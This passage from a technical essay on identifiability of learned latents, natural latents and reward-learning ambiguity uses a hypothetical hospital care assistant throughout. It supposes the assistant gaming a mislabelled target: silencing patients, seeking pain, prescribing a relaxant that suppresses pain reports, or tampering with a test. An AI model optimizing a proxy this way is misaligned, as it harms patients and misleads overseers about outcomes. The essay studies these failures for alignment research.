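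Kirchner tried the score on features from small language models. In one test, eight tokens shared seven planted yes-or-no variables. A sparse autoencoder, which describes data with many features of which only a few are active at a time, closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing every token separately and the best possible score. In another test, the shared variable was a choice among 50 words, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, did better than the autoencoder. Each of the autoencoder's four available features detected a single word, while the four from principal component analysis divided the whole list into broad groups. Kirchner didn't test the agreement theorem itself, but suggests doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts for the same sets of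 tokens.

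## Testing whether an ambiguity changes what a pointer picks out

An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every model in the equivalence class gives the same result. A school that only wants to predict test scores can use either psychologist's model, because the rotation between them doesn't change the predictions. But a school that admits pupils according to "coordinate 1" would admit different pupils under each model. Whether a recovered latent is good enough therefore depends on how it will be used.

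### The same result from every equivalent model

Xi and Bloem-Reddy make this precise by describing the use of a model as a task with two steps. A selection function $s$ chooses some points in the latent space, such as the latent values inferred for certain patients. A function $t$ then computes the output from the model, the data and those points. The task is identifiable if any two equivalent models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ give the same output for all data $x$:

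$$t(\theta, x, s(\theta, x)) = t(\theta', x, s(\theta', x))$$

Suppose one lab models the column of mercury in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. Each sets its latent to 68 and generates an observation. The Celsius model gives a height of 8.8 centimetres and the Fahrenheit model gives 4 centimetres. The number 68 stands for a different temperature in each model, so the task of generating an observation from a chosen latent value isn't identifiable. Researchers run into the same problem when they simulate an intervention by setting a latent to a fixed value.

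It doesn't help much to start from a shared observation and shift the latent. If both labs add 18, the column rises by 1.8 centimetres in one model and by 1 centimetre in the other. Researchers often shift one coordinate in this way to demonstrate that a model has separated its latents. For the result to be the same in both models, the generator transform $A$ must satisfy

$$A(z + \delta e_k) = A(z) + \delta e_k$$

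where $\delta e_k$ is a shift of size $\delta$ along coordinate $k$. If this has to hold for every shift and every starting point, $A$ can only add a constant to the latents, so even a change of unit breaks the task.

Tests of independence are more robust. Some causal discovery methods check whether an observed variable is independent of one recovered latent. An elementwise reparametrization doesn't change the result, because replacing the latent with its cube, or with any other invertible function of it, can't create or destroy independence.

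Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, apply the same reasoning to states of the world instead of models. They call two states $u_1$ and $u_2$ observationally equivalent, written $u_1 \sim_O u_2$, if both give the same distribution of observations. A task is a function $h$ that assigns each state the answer somebody needs. We can recover this answer from the observations only if

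$$u_1 \sim_O u_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(u_1) = h(u_2)$$

The observation partition must refine the task partition, meaning that each group of states that give the same observation must lie entirely within one group of the task partition. For example, a single camera image may be the same for a short corridor and a long one. That doesn't matter if a robot only has to name the colour of the walls, but it does if the robot has to stop before the end. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is standard, and offer it as a way to find where a system loses the information it needs.

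Suppose some stoical patients in severe pain have exactly the same distribution of faces and pulses as patients in no pain, and that the two kinds are equally common. An assistant that has to say which kind a patient is will be wrong half the time, whatever method it uses. In general, the lowest possible error rate for two equally likely states is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event. If patients in pain wince in 60% of hours and the others in 20%, the distance is 0.4 and the error rate after one hour is 30%. Watching for longer reduces that error. But if the two distributions are identical, the distributions of a hundred independent observations are identical too, and the error rate stays at one half. The hospital would need a different sensor.

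### Two questions about a value

A pointer specifies a variable and an ordering or scale on it, so we can split the test into two questions:

- Does the transformation change which states of the world the variable separates?
- Does it change the order or spacing that the goal relies on?

We have to ask these questions about the variable the pointer names, not the whole latent. An invertible map never changes how the pair $(p, c)$ partitions patients, but it can change how a single coordinate partitions them. Patients at $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ both have a value of 2.4 on the coordinate $0.6p + 0.8c$, although one is in pain and the other isn't.

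The table applies both questions to several coordinates that a model might learn in place of pain.

| Learned in place of $p$ | Separates the same states? | Same order? | Same spacing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3p + 2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a different unit |
| $p^2$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $-p$ | Yes | Reversed | Yes |
| None, moderate and severe coded as 2, 0 and 1 | Yes, at three levels | No | No |
| $c$ | No | | |
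| $0.6p + 0.8c$ | No | | |

Keeping the questions apart matters because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. If the coordinate separates the right states, some function of that coordinate alone restores the intended scale. If it gives patients with different amounts of pain the same number, no rescaling will help.

If the latents are identified up to elementwise reparametrization, we can answer the first question for each coordinate, provided we know which coordinate is which. If a pointer refers to the whole natural latent, the isomorphism between natural latents lets us answer the first question for that pointer. Neither result is enough to answer the second question. When there are several latents, identifying them only up to affine maps isn't enough to answer even the first question, because the coordinates can mix.

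### How much of the scale a goal needs

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* lists the four kinds of scale in Stevens's classification: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Each goal in the table requires more of the scale's structure than the one before.

| Goal on the ward | Scale needed | Changes the goal survives |
|---|---|---|
| Find patients with the same level of pain as this one | Nominal | Any one-to-one relabeling |
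| Choose the treatment that is certain to leave the least pain | Ordinal | Any increasing function |
| Choose the treatment with the lowest expected pain | Interval | Multiplication by a positive constant, plus a shift |
| Halve the pain | Ratio | Multiplication by a positive constant |

Natural-latent uniqueness alone provides only a nominal scale, and some goals need more than a ratio scale. For example, the rule "call a doctor when coordinate 1 exceeds 7" fails even if only the unit changes, because 7 is a fixed latent value, like the two labs' 68.

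The third row matters most for a system that has to act under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the relevant theorem: if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way, and this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, $u' = au + b$ with $a > 0$.

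One half of the uniqueness is easy to check. The expected value of $au + b$ is $a$ times the expected value of $u$, plus $b$, so the ranking stays the same. For the other half, take any outcome $v$ between the worst and the best. At some probability $q$, the person is indifferent between having $v$ for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $q$ and the worst otherwise. The utilities must then satisfy

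$$u(v) = q\,u(\text{best}) + (1 - q)\,u(\text{worst})$$

The person's preferences determine $q$, so once we choose numbers for the best and worst outcomes, the numbers for all the others are fixed. If we choose different numbers for the best and worst outcomes, keeping the best above the worst, all the numbers change by a single positive affine transformation.

### What the care assistant would do

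Suppose a programmer has told the care assistant to minimize coordinate 1, believing it is pain. A patient is at $(4, 5)$, in moderate pain and complaining a good deal, mostly about the food. The assistant has three options: do nothing, give a painkiller that removes the pain but not the complaints, or discourage complaints, which silences the patient but makes the pain slightly worse. The table shows the value of coordinate 1 after each action, for several versions of that coordinate.

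| Coordinate 1 | Do nothing: $(4, 5)$ | Painkiller: $(0, 5)$ | Silence: $(5, 0)$ | The assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 4 | 0 | 5 | Painkiller |
| $3p + 2$ | 14 | 2 | 17 | Painkiller |
| $p^2$ | 16 | 0 | 25 | Painkiller |
| $-p$ | −4 | 0 | −5 | Silence |
| $c$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | Silence |
| $0.6p + 0.8c$ | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Silence |

With the sign flipped, the assistant seeks pain, so it silences the patient because that is the most painful option. With the coordinates swapped, it minimizes complaints. The mixture in the last row still gives pain some weight, but silencing the patient lowers the coordinate from 6.4 to 3.0, more than a perfect painkiller could.

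Squaring the coordinate makes no difference in this table because each action has a certain result. It does when the results are uncertain. Suppose one drug always leaves a pain of 4, while another leaves a pain of 0 or 7 with equal probability. The second drug has the lower expected pain:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(7) = 3.5 < 4$$

After squaring, the first drug has the lower expected value:

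$$4^2 = 16 < \tfrac{1}{2}(0^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(7^2) = 24.5$$

Even a mild distortion can reverse the choice. If the learned coordinate is $p^k$, the choice changes once $(7/4)^k$ exceeds 2, at about $k = 1.24$.

The pain score $p$ may not be the right scale either. A patient who dreads severe pain may consider 7 more than twice as bad as 4, and would then want the first drug. For choices under uncertainty, the spacing of the scale has to match the person's preferences between lotteries, and the spacing of a ten-point questionnaire may not.

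Relabeling a natural latent can produce stranger behaviour. Suppose no pain is coded as 2, moderate pain as 0 and severe pain as 1. An assistant that minimizes the code will treat patients in severe pain only until their pain is moderate, and will try to cause moderate pain in patients who have none. An assistant that minimizes the exclusive-or of pain and complaints could respond to a silent patient in pain by getting the patient to complain.

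The harm from an ambiguity also depends on the available actions. If the assistant can only give the painkiller or do nothing, the mixture $0.6p + 0.8c$ leads to the right choice, since 4.0 is less than 6.4. The same pointer leads to the wrong choice when the hospital gives the assistant a loudspeaker to talk to patients. A trial with few possible actions is therefore weak evidence that a pointer is correct.

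### Carrying the goal along

None of these transformations would do any harm if the goal changed with the coordinates. Let $U_a$ be a utility function written for model $a$, and let $A$ be any bijection that takes the latents of model $a$ to those of model $b$. Define the utility function for model $b$ by first undoing $A$:

$$U_b(z) = U_a(A^{-1}(z))$$

If an action leads to the uncertain latent state $Z$ in model $a$, it leads to $A(Z)$ in model $b$. The two expected utilities are equal:

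$$E[U_b(A(Z))] = E[U_a(A^{-1}(A(Z)))] = E[U_a(Z)]$$

So both models rank all actions the same way, however much $A$ mixes or distorts the coordinates. For example, if the new coordinate is $q = p^2$ and the old utility was $-p$, the new utility is $-\sqrt{q}$. The certain drug still gets $-4$ and the uncertain one $-3.5$.

The mixture works too, although the goal then has to refer to both coordinates. Suppose the new coordinates are

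$$m_1 = 0.6p + 0.8c, \qquad m_2 = -0.8p + 0.6c$$

We can recover the pain as $0.6m_1 - 0.8m_2$. Before the assistant acts, the patient is at $(6.4, -0.2)$ in the new coordinates, which gives a pain of 4. Silencing the patient moves them to $(3, -4)$, which gives a pain of 5, so an assistant that minimized this combination would not silence anyone.

Saulus and colleagues prove a similar result for the hidden factors in their causal models. If a factor's value is replaced by any one-to-one function of it, and the mechanisms that take the factor as input are adjusted to undo that function first, all the observed variables behave as before, with or without interventions. A goal that depends on the factor is in effect one more such mechanism, so it needs the same adjustment. Training adjusts the mechanisms inside the model automatically, but if nobody adjusts the goal outside it, the goal is applied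 to the transformed value as if it were the original.

Saulus and colleagues show that if each factor is a linear function of the variables that influence it, the only remaining ambiguity is a map of the form $\alpha z + \beta$, with $\alpha$ not equal to zero. An unadjusted goal based on expected pain would still work under such a map if $\alpha$ were positive, but if $\alpha$ were negative, the assistant would seek pain.

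Accuracy tests don't detect this kind of failure. Suppose the hospital retrains the assistant and keeps the instruction to minimize coordinate 1. The new model predicts winces and pulses as well as the old one did, but its first coordinate may now represent complaints. If the engineers have both models, they can compute the map between them as $f_b^{-1} \circ f_a$ and use it to translate the goal. But when the goal comes from a person, they don't have that person's generator and would have to estimate the map from labelled examples.

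### Is isomorphism too cheap?

Natural-latent theory implies that two agents' latents are isomorphic, but philosophers have long suspected that isomorphism guarantees very little. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science can describe the world only up to isomorphism, meaning that we can learn how unobservable things are arranged but not what they are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* recounts, the mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied a year later that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. If any set of pairs of objects counts as a relation, any collection with enough objects has some relation with whatever structure we like. When we learn that the world has a particular structure, we therefore learn only how many objects it contains.

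William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the objection in 1985 to theories that also mention observable things. If we replace the word "electron" in a theory with a variable, the theory claims only that something plays the electron's role. They pointed out that if the theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, the rewritten theory is automatically true, provided the world contains the right number of objects.

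We can construct a case of Newman's problem on the ward. In the table of faces and pulses, 50% of patients are in no pain, 30% in moderate pain and 20% in severe pain. Suppose every patient also draws a lottery ticket that is white, blue or red with the same three probabilities. Pain level and ticket colour then have the same structure, in the sense that a one-to-one map takes one distribution to the other. But a pointer to ticket colour would be useless to the hospital.

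Informational isomorphism rules out the tickets because they don't determine the pain. Pain has an entropy of 1.49 bits, and knowing a patient's ticket doesn't reduce it. The nurse's word "severe" is tied to a pulse of 110, and any natural latent over the same observables must also have a value tied to that pulse. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the link to observations also lets a researcher interpret a neural network trained on rolls of a die. If some activations are approximately a natural latent over two batches of a hundred rolls, they must approximately encode the die's bias, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

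This reply works only for the latent as a whole. Newman's objection still applies within it. "One of two independent fair bits" is a purely structural description, and if it fits pain and complaints, it also fits their exclusive-or.

The reply also has a drawback, because an exact natural latent over the face and the pulse is a function of them, so it can't distinguish pain from anything else that always occurs with the same faces and pulses. Suppose the assistant finds a drug that relaxes the face and steadies the pulse without relieving pain. Before anyone used the drug, pain and its outward signs always occurred together, so the uniqueness theorem applied equally to both. Afterwards, a pointer to the natural latent may track the signs instead of the pain. This resembles Demopoulos and Friedman's conclusion that Russell's position collapses into claims about observations. A reader commenting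 on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raises a similar worry about caring only for the latents that explain a dependence between observables, and compares it with wireheading, in which a system tampers with the signal it is supposed to improve.

Philosophers have looked for constraints besides observations that could narrow down the candidates. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested in 2006 that we keep the original meaning of words that apply to both observable and unobservable things. For example, winces and pains can both last an hour, so a rival to pain would need the right duration. Demopoulos answered that the rewritten theory would still contain only the original's observational content and a claim about how many things there are.

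Melia and Saatsi also proposed counting only natural or causally significant properties. Demopoulos objected that a theory can make significant claims about unnatural relations too, so the proposal may fail as a general account of what theories mean. But a hospital doesn't need a general account to rule out the exclusive-or, because trials that change pain and complaints separately are enough.

### What other uses need

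People who study the internals of neural networks face the same question about how much ambiguity they can accept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose a minimal guarantee for each of three common uses:

| Use | Proposed minimal guarantee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | Up to affine maps | A straight boundary between the classes stays straight |
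| Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations | Up to mixing within blocks | A concept may occupy several coordinates, as long as other concepts don't share them |
| Editing a single piece of stored knowledge | Elementwise | The editor must find an individual coordinate |

They present this as a research question rather than a result, and ask what the weakest sufficient guarantees are in practice. The table describes what someone can do after refitting the classifier or finding the steering vector again in each new model. If we reuse an old classifier after an affine map has moved the latents, its boundary will usually be in the wrong place.

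The paper also calls elementwise recovery the strongest of the three guarantees. That is right only if each coordinate is recovered up to rescaling. If a coordinate is recovered only up to a curved function, the straight boundary $p + c = 5$ can become curved, so an elementwise guarantee may not suffice for the first use.

Another approach is to look for quantities that are the same in every equivalent model. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) shows that distances between latent points can be such quantities if they are measured among the observations. The generator maps any curve between two latent points to a curve among the observations, and the geodesic distance between the points is the length of the shortest curve produced this way.

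Suppose that a patient's expected pulse is $60 + 5p$, where $p$ is their pain level. As pain rises from 4 to 7, the pulse rises from 80 to 95, so the distance between those states is 15 beats. A model that uses $q = p^2$ must predict a pulse of $60 + 5\sqrt{q}$. The two states are now at 16 and 49, but their pulses are still 80 and 95, so the distance is still 15 beats. If the generators are smooth and one-to-one, and their derivatives have full column rank, every transformation in the equivalence class preserves geodesic distances, angles and volumes. Ordinary straight-line distances between latents are only identifiable if the generator's output forms a flat surface.

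Syrota and colleagues tested this by training 30 models from different random starting points on handwritten digits and measuring the geodesic and straight-line distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each model. They repeated this with photographs of faces. In both cases, the geodesic distances varied less across models, relative to their average, than the straight-line distances. The result for faces is encouraging because the theorem requires a one-to-one generator, and the face model's generator wasn't guaranteed to be one.

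A goal such as "keep this patient's condition close to what it was yesterday" could therefore survive retraining. But a distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the patient is getting better or worse. The size of the distance also comes from the measurements, and Syrota and colleagues stress that somebody has to choose how to compare observations. A difference of 15 heartbeats has no fixed relation to how much a patient minds the pain.

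### Ambiguity in learned rewards

Designers often have a system learn a utility function from human behaviour or judgments instead of writing one by hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses partitions to analyse what such learning leaves undetermined. The latent variable here is the reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes.

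A source of data divides all possible reward functions into groups whose members would produce the same data. An application divides them into groups whose members would lead to the same outcome, such as the same best plan. The data are sufficient for the application if each data group lies within a single outcome group. This is the same condition as Jiao and colleagues', with reward functions in place of states of the world.

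Some of the ambiguity is harmless for planning. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Potential shaping adds the following amount to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 10 when a patient is in a private room and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent gets 9 points for moving a patient into a private room, loses 1 point for every further day there, and loses 10 when the patient leaves. If the patient leaves the next day, the total discounted effect is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. If the patient never leaves, it is $9 - (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0$. In general, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every plan from the same start changes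 by the same amount, so the same plan is still best.

For noisily rational agents, which favour better actions without always choosing the best one, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a fixed environment leaves undetermined exactly these shaping terms and the rewards in situations the agent never reaches. Someone who only wants to imitate the agent's plans can ignore the ambiguity, but someone who reads the learned reward to find out what the agent values might wrongly conclude that it cares about private rooms. *Learning from Failures* (2025) observes that attempts to reconstruct the rewards behind language models trained on human feedback have the same problem.

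Error-free comparisons between pairs of outcomes can leave a more harmful ambiguity, because they show only how people rank the outcomes. Squaring the pain score doesn't change which of two patients is worse off, so no number of these comparisons can settle whether the assistant should choose the certain drug or the uncertain one. Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as insufficient even for finding the best plan in environments that involve chance. Preferences between lotteries would be enough, because they determine the total reward of each course of events up to a positive affine transformation.

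Mistakes can actually help. In a common model of human judgment, people choose the better of two options more reliably when the difference is larger. If the options have total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } 2)}{P(\text{choose } 1)} = \beta\,(G_2 - G_1)$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. Suppose people choose the better option 73% of the time for one pair and 88% of the time for another. The logarithms of the odds are about 1 and 2, so the second difference is twice as large as the first. The error rates have revealed the spacing. But this depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way that the formula describes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise carry no such information.

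An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also become harmful in another. Suppose a drug relieves pain in half of all patients. One reward function gives 10 points for relief and 0 for no relief, while another does the opposite. Giving the drug has an expected reward of 5 under either function, so if a massage is worth 3 points under both, an agent with either function will choose the drug. In a hospital where the drug works for 90% of patients, its expected reward is 9 under the first function and 1 under the second. An agent with the first function would still choose the drug there, but an agent with the second would choose the massage.

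Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data depend only on expected rewards, as an expert's choices of action do, then the learned expected reward in the new environment could take any value wherever the chances of the next state differ between the two environments. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on the next state.

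*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers the case where we are uncertain about both an agent's rewards and its beliefs about its environment. Several combinations of belief and reward may explain everything the agent has done so far but predict different actions after the environment changes. If a nurse keeps giving a drug that has stopped working, we may not be able to tell from these actions alone whether the nurse values something other than relief or believes the drug still works.

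## When the conditions hold only approximately

In practice, a pulse is sometimes misleading, and two models of the same ward never give exactly the same predictions, so both theories need approximate versions. These versions allow the models to differ in cases that rarely appear in the data, but a system can make those cases common through its own actions.

### What a small error promises

If two natural latents $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda^*$ meet their conditions with small errors, the uniqueness theorem implies that they are approximately isomorphic, meaning $H(\Lambda^* \mid \Lambda)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda^*)$ are both small. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this implies that some function of one variable usually equals the other.

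It does. Given a value of $\Lambda$, guess the most probable value of $\Lambda^*$, and let $p$ be its probability. No other value is more probable, so the remaining entropy is at least $\log_2(1/p)$, which is at least $1.44(1-p)$. Averaging over the values of $\Lambda$ gives

$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \le 0.69\, H(\Lambda^* \mid \Lambda)$$

With a conditional entropy of 0.01 bits, the guess is right at least 99.3% of the time. But this accuracy is an average over the distribution the agents learned from, and a system that acts on the world changes that distribution.

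### Pain and reported pain

Let $P$ be 1 on days when a patient is in pain, and let $R$ be 1 on days when the patient reports pain. The table shows 1,000 patient-days.

| | Reports pain | Reports no pain |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 299 | 1 |
| Not in pain | 0 | 700 |

The one patient who was in pain and didn't report it had received a muscle relaxant that prevents speech and movement but doesn't relieve pain.

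Let $D$ be 1 when $P$ and $R$ differ, which has a probability of 0.001. Anyone who knows $R$ and $D$ can work out $P$, so

$$H(P \mid R) \le H(D) = 0.001 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.001} + 0.999 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.0114 \text{ bits}$$

The same limit applies to $H(R \mid P)$. The actual values in this table are 0.0109 and 0.0097 bits, so pain and reported pain are very nearly isomorphic.

Now suppose the care assistant may prescribe drugs and its pointer refers to $R$. It has 100 patients in pain. A painkiller would work for 80 of them, leaving 20 reports of pain, while the muscle relaxant would leave no reports. The assistant therefore prescribes the relaxant, and $P$ and $R$ then differ for every patient.

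Recalculating the conditional entropy for these patients wouldn't reveal the problem. All of them are in pain and none reports it, so both variables are constant and both conditional entropies are zero. Each variable still determines the other, but the rule that connects them has changed from "the same" to "the opposite". A better test is how often the old rule fails after each action $a$ that the system could take:

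$$\max_a\, P\big(P \neq R \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the system takes the action, rather than that someone observes it occurring. Pain and reported pain agree 99.9% of the time overall, but never among patients in pain who get the relaxant.

The damage depends on how far the system can shift the distribution. If its actions make no outcome more than $w$ times as likely as before, the probability of an event that started at $\delta$ can't rise above $w\delta$. An assistant limited to $w = 10$ could raise the rate of disagreement from 0.1% to no more than 1%. But a single drug can be enough to make the disagreement certain, which is a thousandfold increase.

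### Latents with noise of their own

Patients with the same facial expression and pulse may still feel different amounts of pain. Pain then fails the redundancy condition, which requires each observable to determine the latent almost completely. A looser definition allows for this, and the table compares it with the strict one, which defines deterministic natural latents.

| | Deterministic natural latent | Stochastic natural latent |
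|---|---|---|
| Redundancy errors | $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ | $I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1)$ and $I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2)$ |
| Mediation error | $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ | $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ |

The stochastic version requires only that, once we know one observable, the other tells us almost nothing more about the latent. The difference between the two redundancy errors is the uncertainty that remains when we know both observables:

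$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda \mid X_1, X_2)$$

A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, you can learn nearly as much about the temperature from either one as from both. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly which side of that point the temperature is on.

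Stochastic latents have a weaker form of uniqueness. Suppose two analysts each record a patient's pain level and the result of a private coin toss. If the pain level is an exact natural latent, both records are exact stochastic natural latents, but neither analyst can work out the other's coin toss. The conditions guarantee only that we can compute one latent from the other plus independent noise, as *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes. That is harmless for a coin toss, but if the unpredictable part is the pain that a patient's face and pulse don't show, an AI assistant can only fill it in with random numbers.

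When a stochastic natural latent is exact, we can remove the noise and keep a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that this also works when the conditions hold only approximately, which would let them use the stronger uniqueness theorem without excluding noisy latents.

### A proof, a flaw and another proof

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that starts by resampling the latent, which means replacing its value with a fresh draw from its distribution given $X_2$ alone. Given $X_2$, the new latent is independent of $X_1$, so one redundancy error is zero. The next step is to find a latent whose errors can't all be reduced at once, and merge any of its values that have the same implications for the observables. The resulting latent is deterministic.

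The proof needs resampling not to make the other errors much worse. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, also by Wentworth and Lorell, had argued that the remaining redundancy error could become at most nine times as large as the original limit on the errors. Their measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

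It measures how strongly, on average, an observation drawn from $P$ counts as evidence for $P$ over $Q$.

Their argument only had to deal with tiny errors. Replacing the latent with a blank most of the time shrinks every error by the same factor, so a bound on the ratio between tiny errors also holds for errors of any size. For tiny errors, they replaced the KL divergence with a simpler approximation based on the square roots of the probabilities.

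While trying to improve the proof's bound, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this approximation fails. It requires $P(x)/Q(x)$ to be close to 1, but the trick shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose that $P$ gives an event a probability of $4z$ and $Q$ gives it $z$. For small $z$, the true divergence is about $2.55z$ in natural units and the approximation gives $2z$, so the approximation remains about a fifth too low however small $z$ becomes.

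Gillen and Harwood also found counterexamples to the result itself. In one, the error after resampling was more than ten times the larger of the original redundancy errors, and in later examples the ratio grew without limit. In their tests, Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases, where one outcome had almost all the probability, but had taken them for numerical errors.

About two weeks after Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw, Lorell repaired the resampling step for a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

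$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q \,\|\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\big)$$

When errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. A reader suggests that the change helps because the KL divergence averages over $P$, so it can be small even if an event that is rare under $P$ is common under $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence counts such an event too. But the bounds for approximate isomorphism use entropy and KL divergence, so this result didn't settle the original conjecture.

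Gillen and Harwood then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reports a numerical search over observables with two or three values each, in which the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

Their attempted proof relied on showing that no stochastic latent could have a much lower total error than the best of three simple deterministic latents. The first is a constant, which has a total error of $I(X_1; X_2)$ because it explains none of the dependence between the observables. The other two are a copy of $X_1$, with a total error of $H(X_1 \mid X_2)$, and a copy of $X_2$, with a total error of $H(X_2 \mid X_1)$. A reader pointed out that the claim fails for two strings of $2k$ random bits that share their first $k$ bits. The shared half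 is an exact natural latent, but each simple latent has a total error of $k$ bits.

In August 2026 Lorell settled the conjecture with a proof that he produced with the help of large language models and checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. For any distribution over two observables with finitely many values, and any latent $\Lambda$, there is a function $\Gamma$ of the observables such that

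$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \le C\,\big[\, I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) \,\big]$$

with $C = 1{,}771$. The constant is the same for every distribution, however many values the observables have. Contributors to the discussion that followed lowered it to 698 and then to 96. One contributor showed that no constant below 1.948 can work, and also proved a version for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

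The theorem has to limit the sum of the errors, because the individual errors can't always be preserved. The two infection tests are both positive for 45 patients in every 100, both negative for 45, and in disagreement for 10. A latent that reveals the first test's result 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.526 bits, and its only redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. A constant has a slightly higher mediation error, 0.531 bits. Any other function of the two results has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits in total, a hundred times as much as the stochastic latent. This ratio grows if the latent reveals the result less often.

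### What the constant means

Replacing a stochastic latent with a deterministic one can change what the latent represents, as the same two tests show. Suppose that half of the patients are infected and that each test is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, which produces the proportions above. The infection is an exact mediator, and once we know either test result, the other adds 0.17 bits of information about the infection. The infection's total error as a stochastic latent is therefore 0.34 bits. The best deterministic latent has a total error of 0.47 bits, 1.4 times as much, but it is a copy of one test's result. A hospital that wants fewer infections should not use that latent as its assistant's target, because the assistant could reduce positive results by tampering with the test.

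The theorem allows the ratio to be much larger than 1.4. The table shows the theorem's guarantee for a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits.

| Constant | Guaranteed total error of some deterministic latent |
|---|---|
| 1,771, from the first proof | 17.7 bits |
| 96, from later work | 0.96 bits |
| 1.948, the lowest value that nobody has ruled out | about 0.02 bits |

Only the last of these guarantees would help with the ward's faces and pulses. A copy of the face already has a total error of just 0.65 bits, so a guarantee of 0.96 bits adds nothing. With a constant of 96, the theorem is useful on that ward only if the stochastic latent's error is below about 0.007 bits. The numerical searches suggest the true constant is close to 2, and Lorell hopes to bring the proven one down to between 2 and 5.

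Even the best possible constant wouldn't solve the problem of rare events. Two yes-or-no variables can have a conditional entropy of 0.02 bits and still differ on about one day in 500.

### When two agents nearly agree

Wentworth and Lorell prove that their translation theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that both agents assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. They have since acknowledged that the theorem isn't always robust when the agents only approximately agree on them.

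*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A communication line takes in a million random bits, $X_1$, and outputs a million bits, $X_2$. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the line being broken and the output being unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the line is broken, and assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to a perfect copy.

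For Alice, the message $X_1$ is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the expected uncertainty about it given the output is about $10^6 \times 2^{-50}$, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is an approximate natural latent with an error of about the same size. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, yet the KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in each direction, because each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of roughly $2^{-50}$. We can make the difference between the latents arbitrarily large relative to the divergence by making the message longer and these probabilities smaller.

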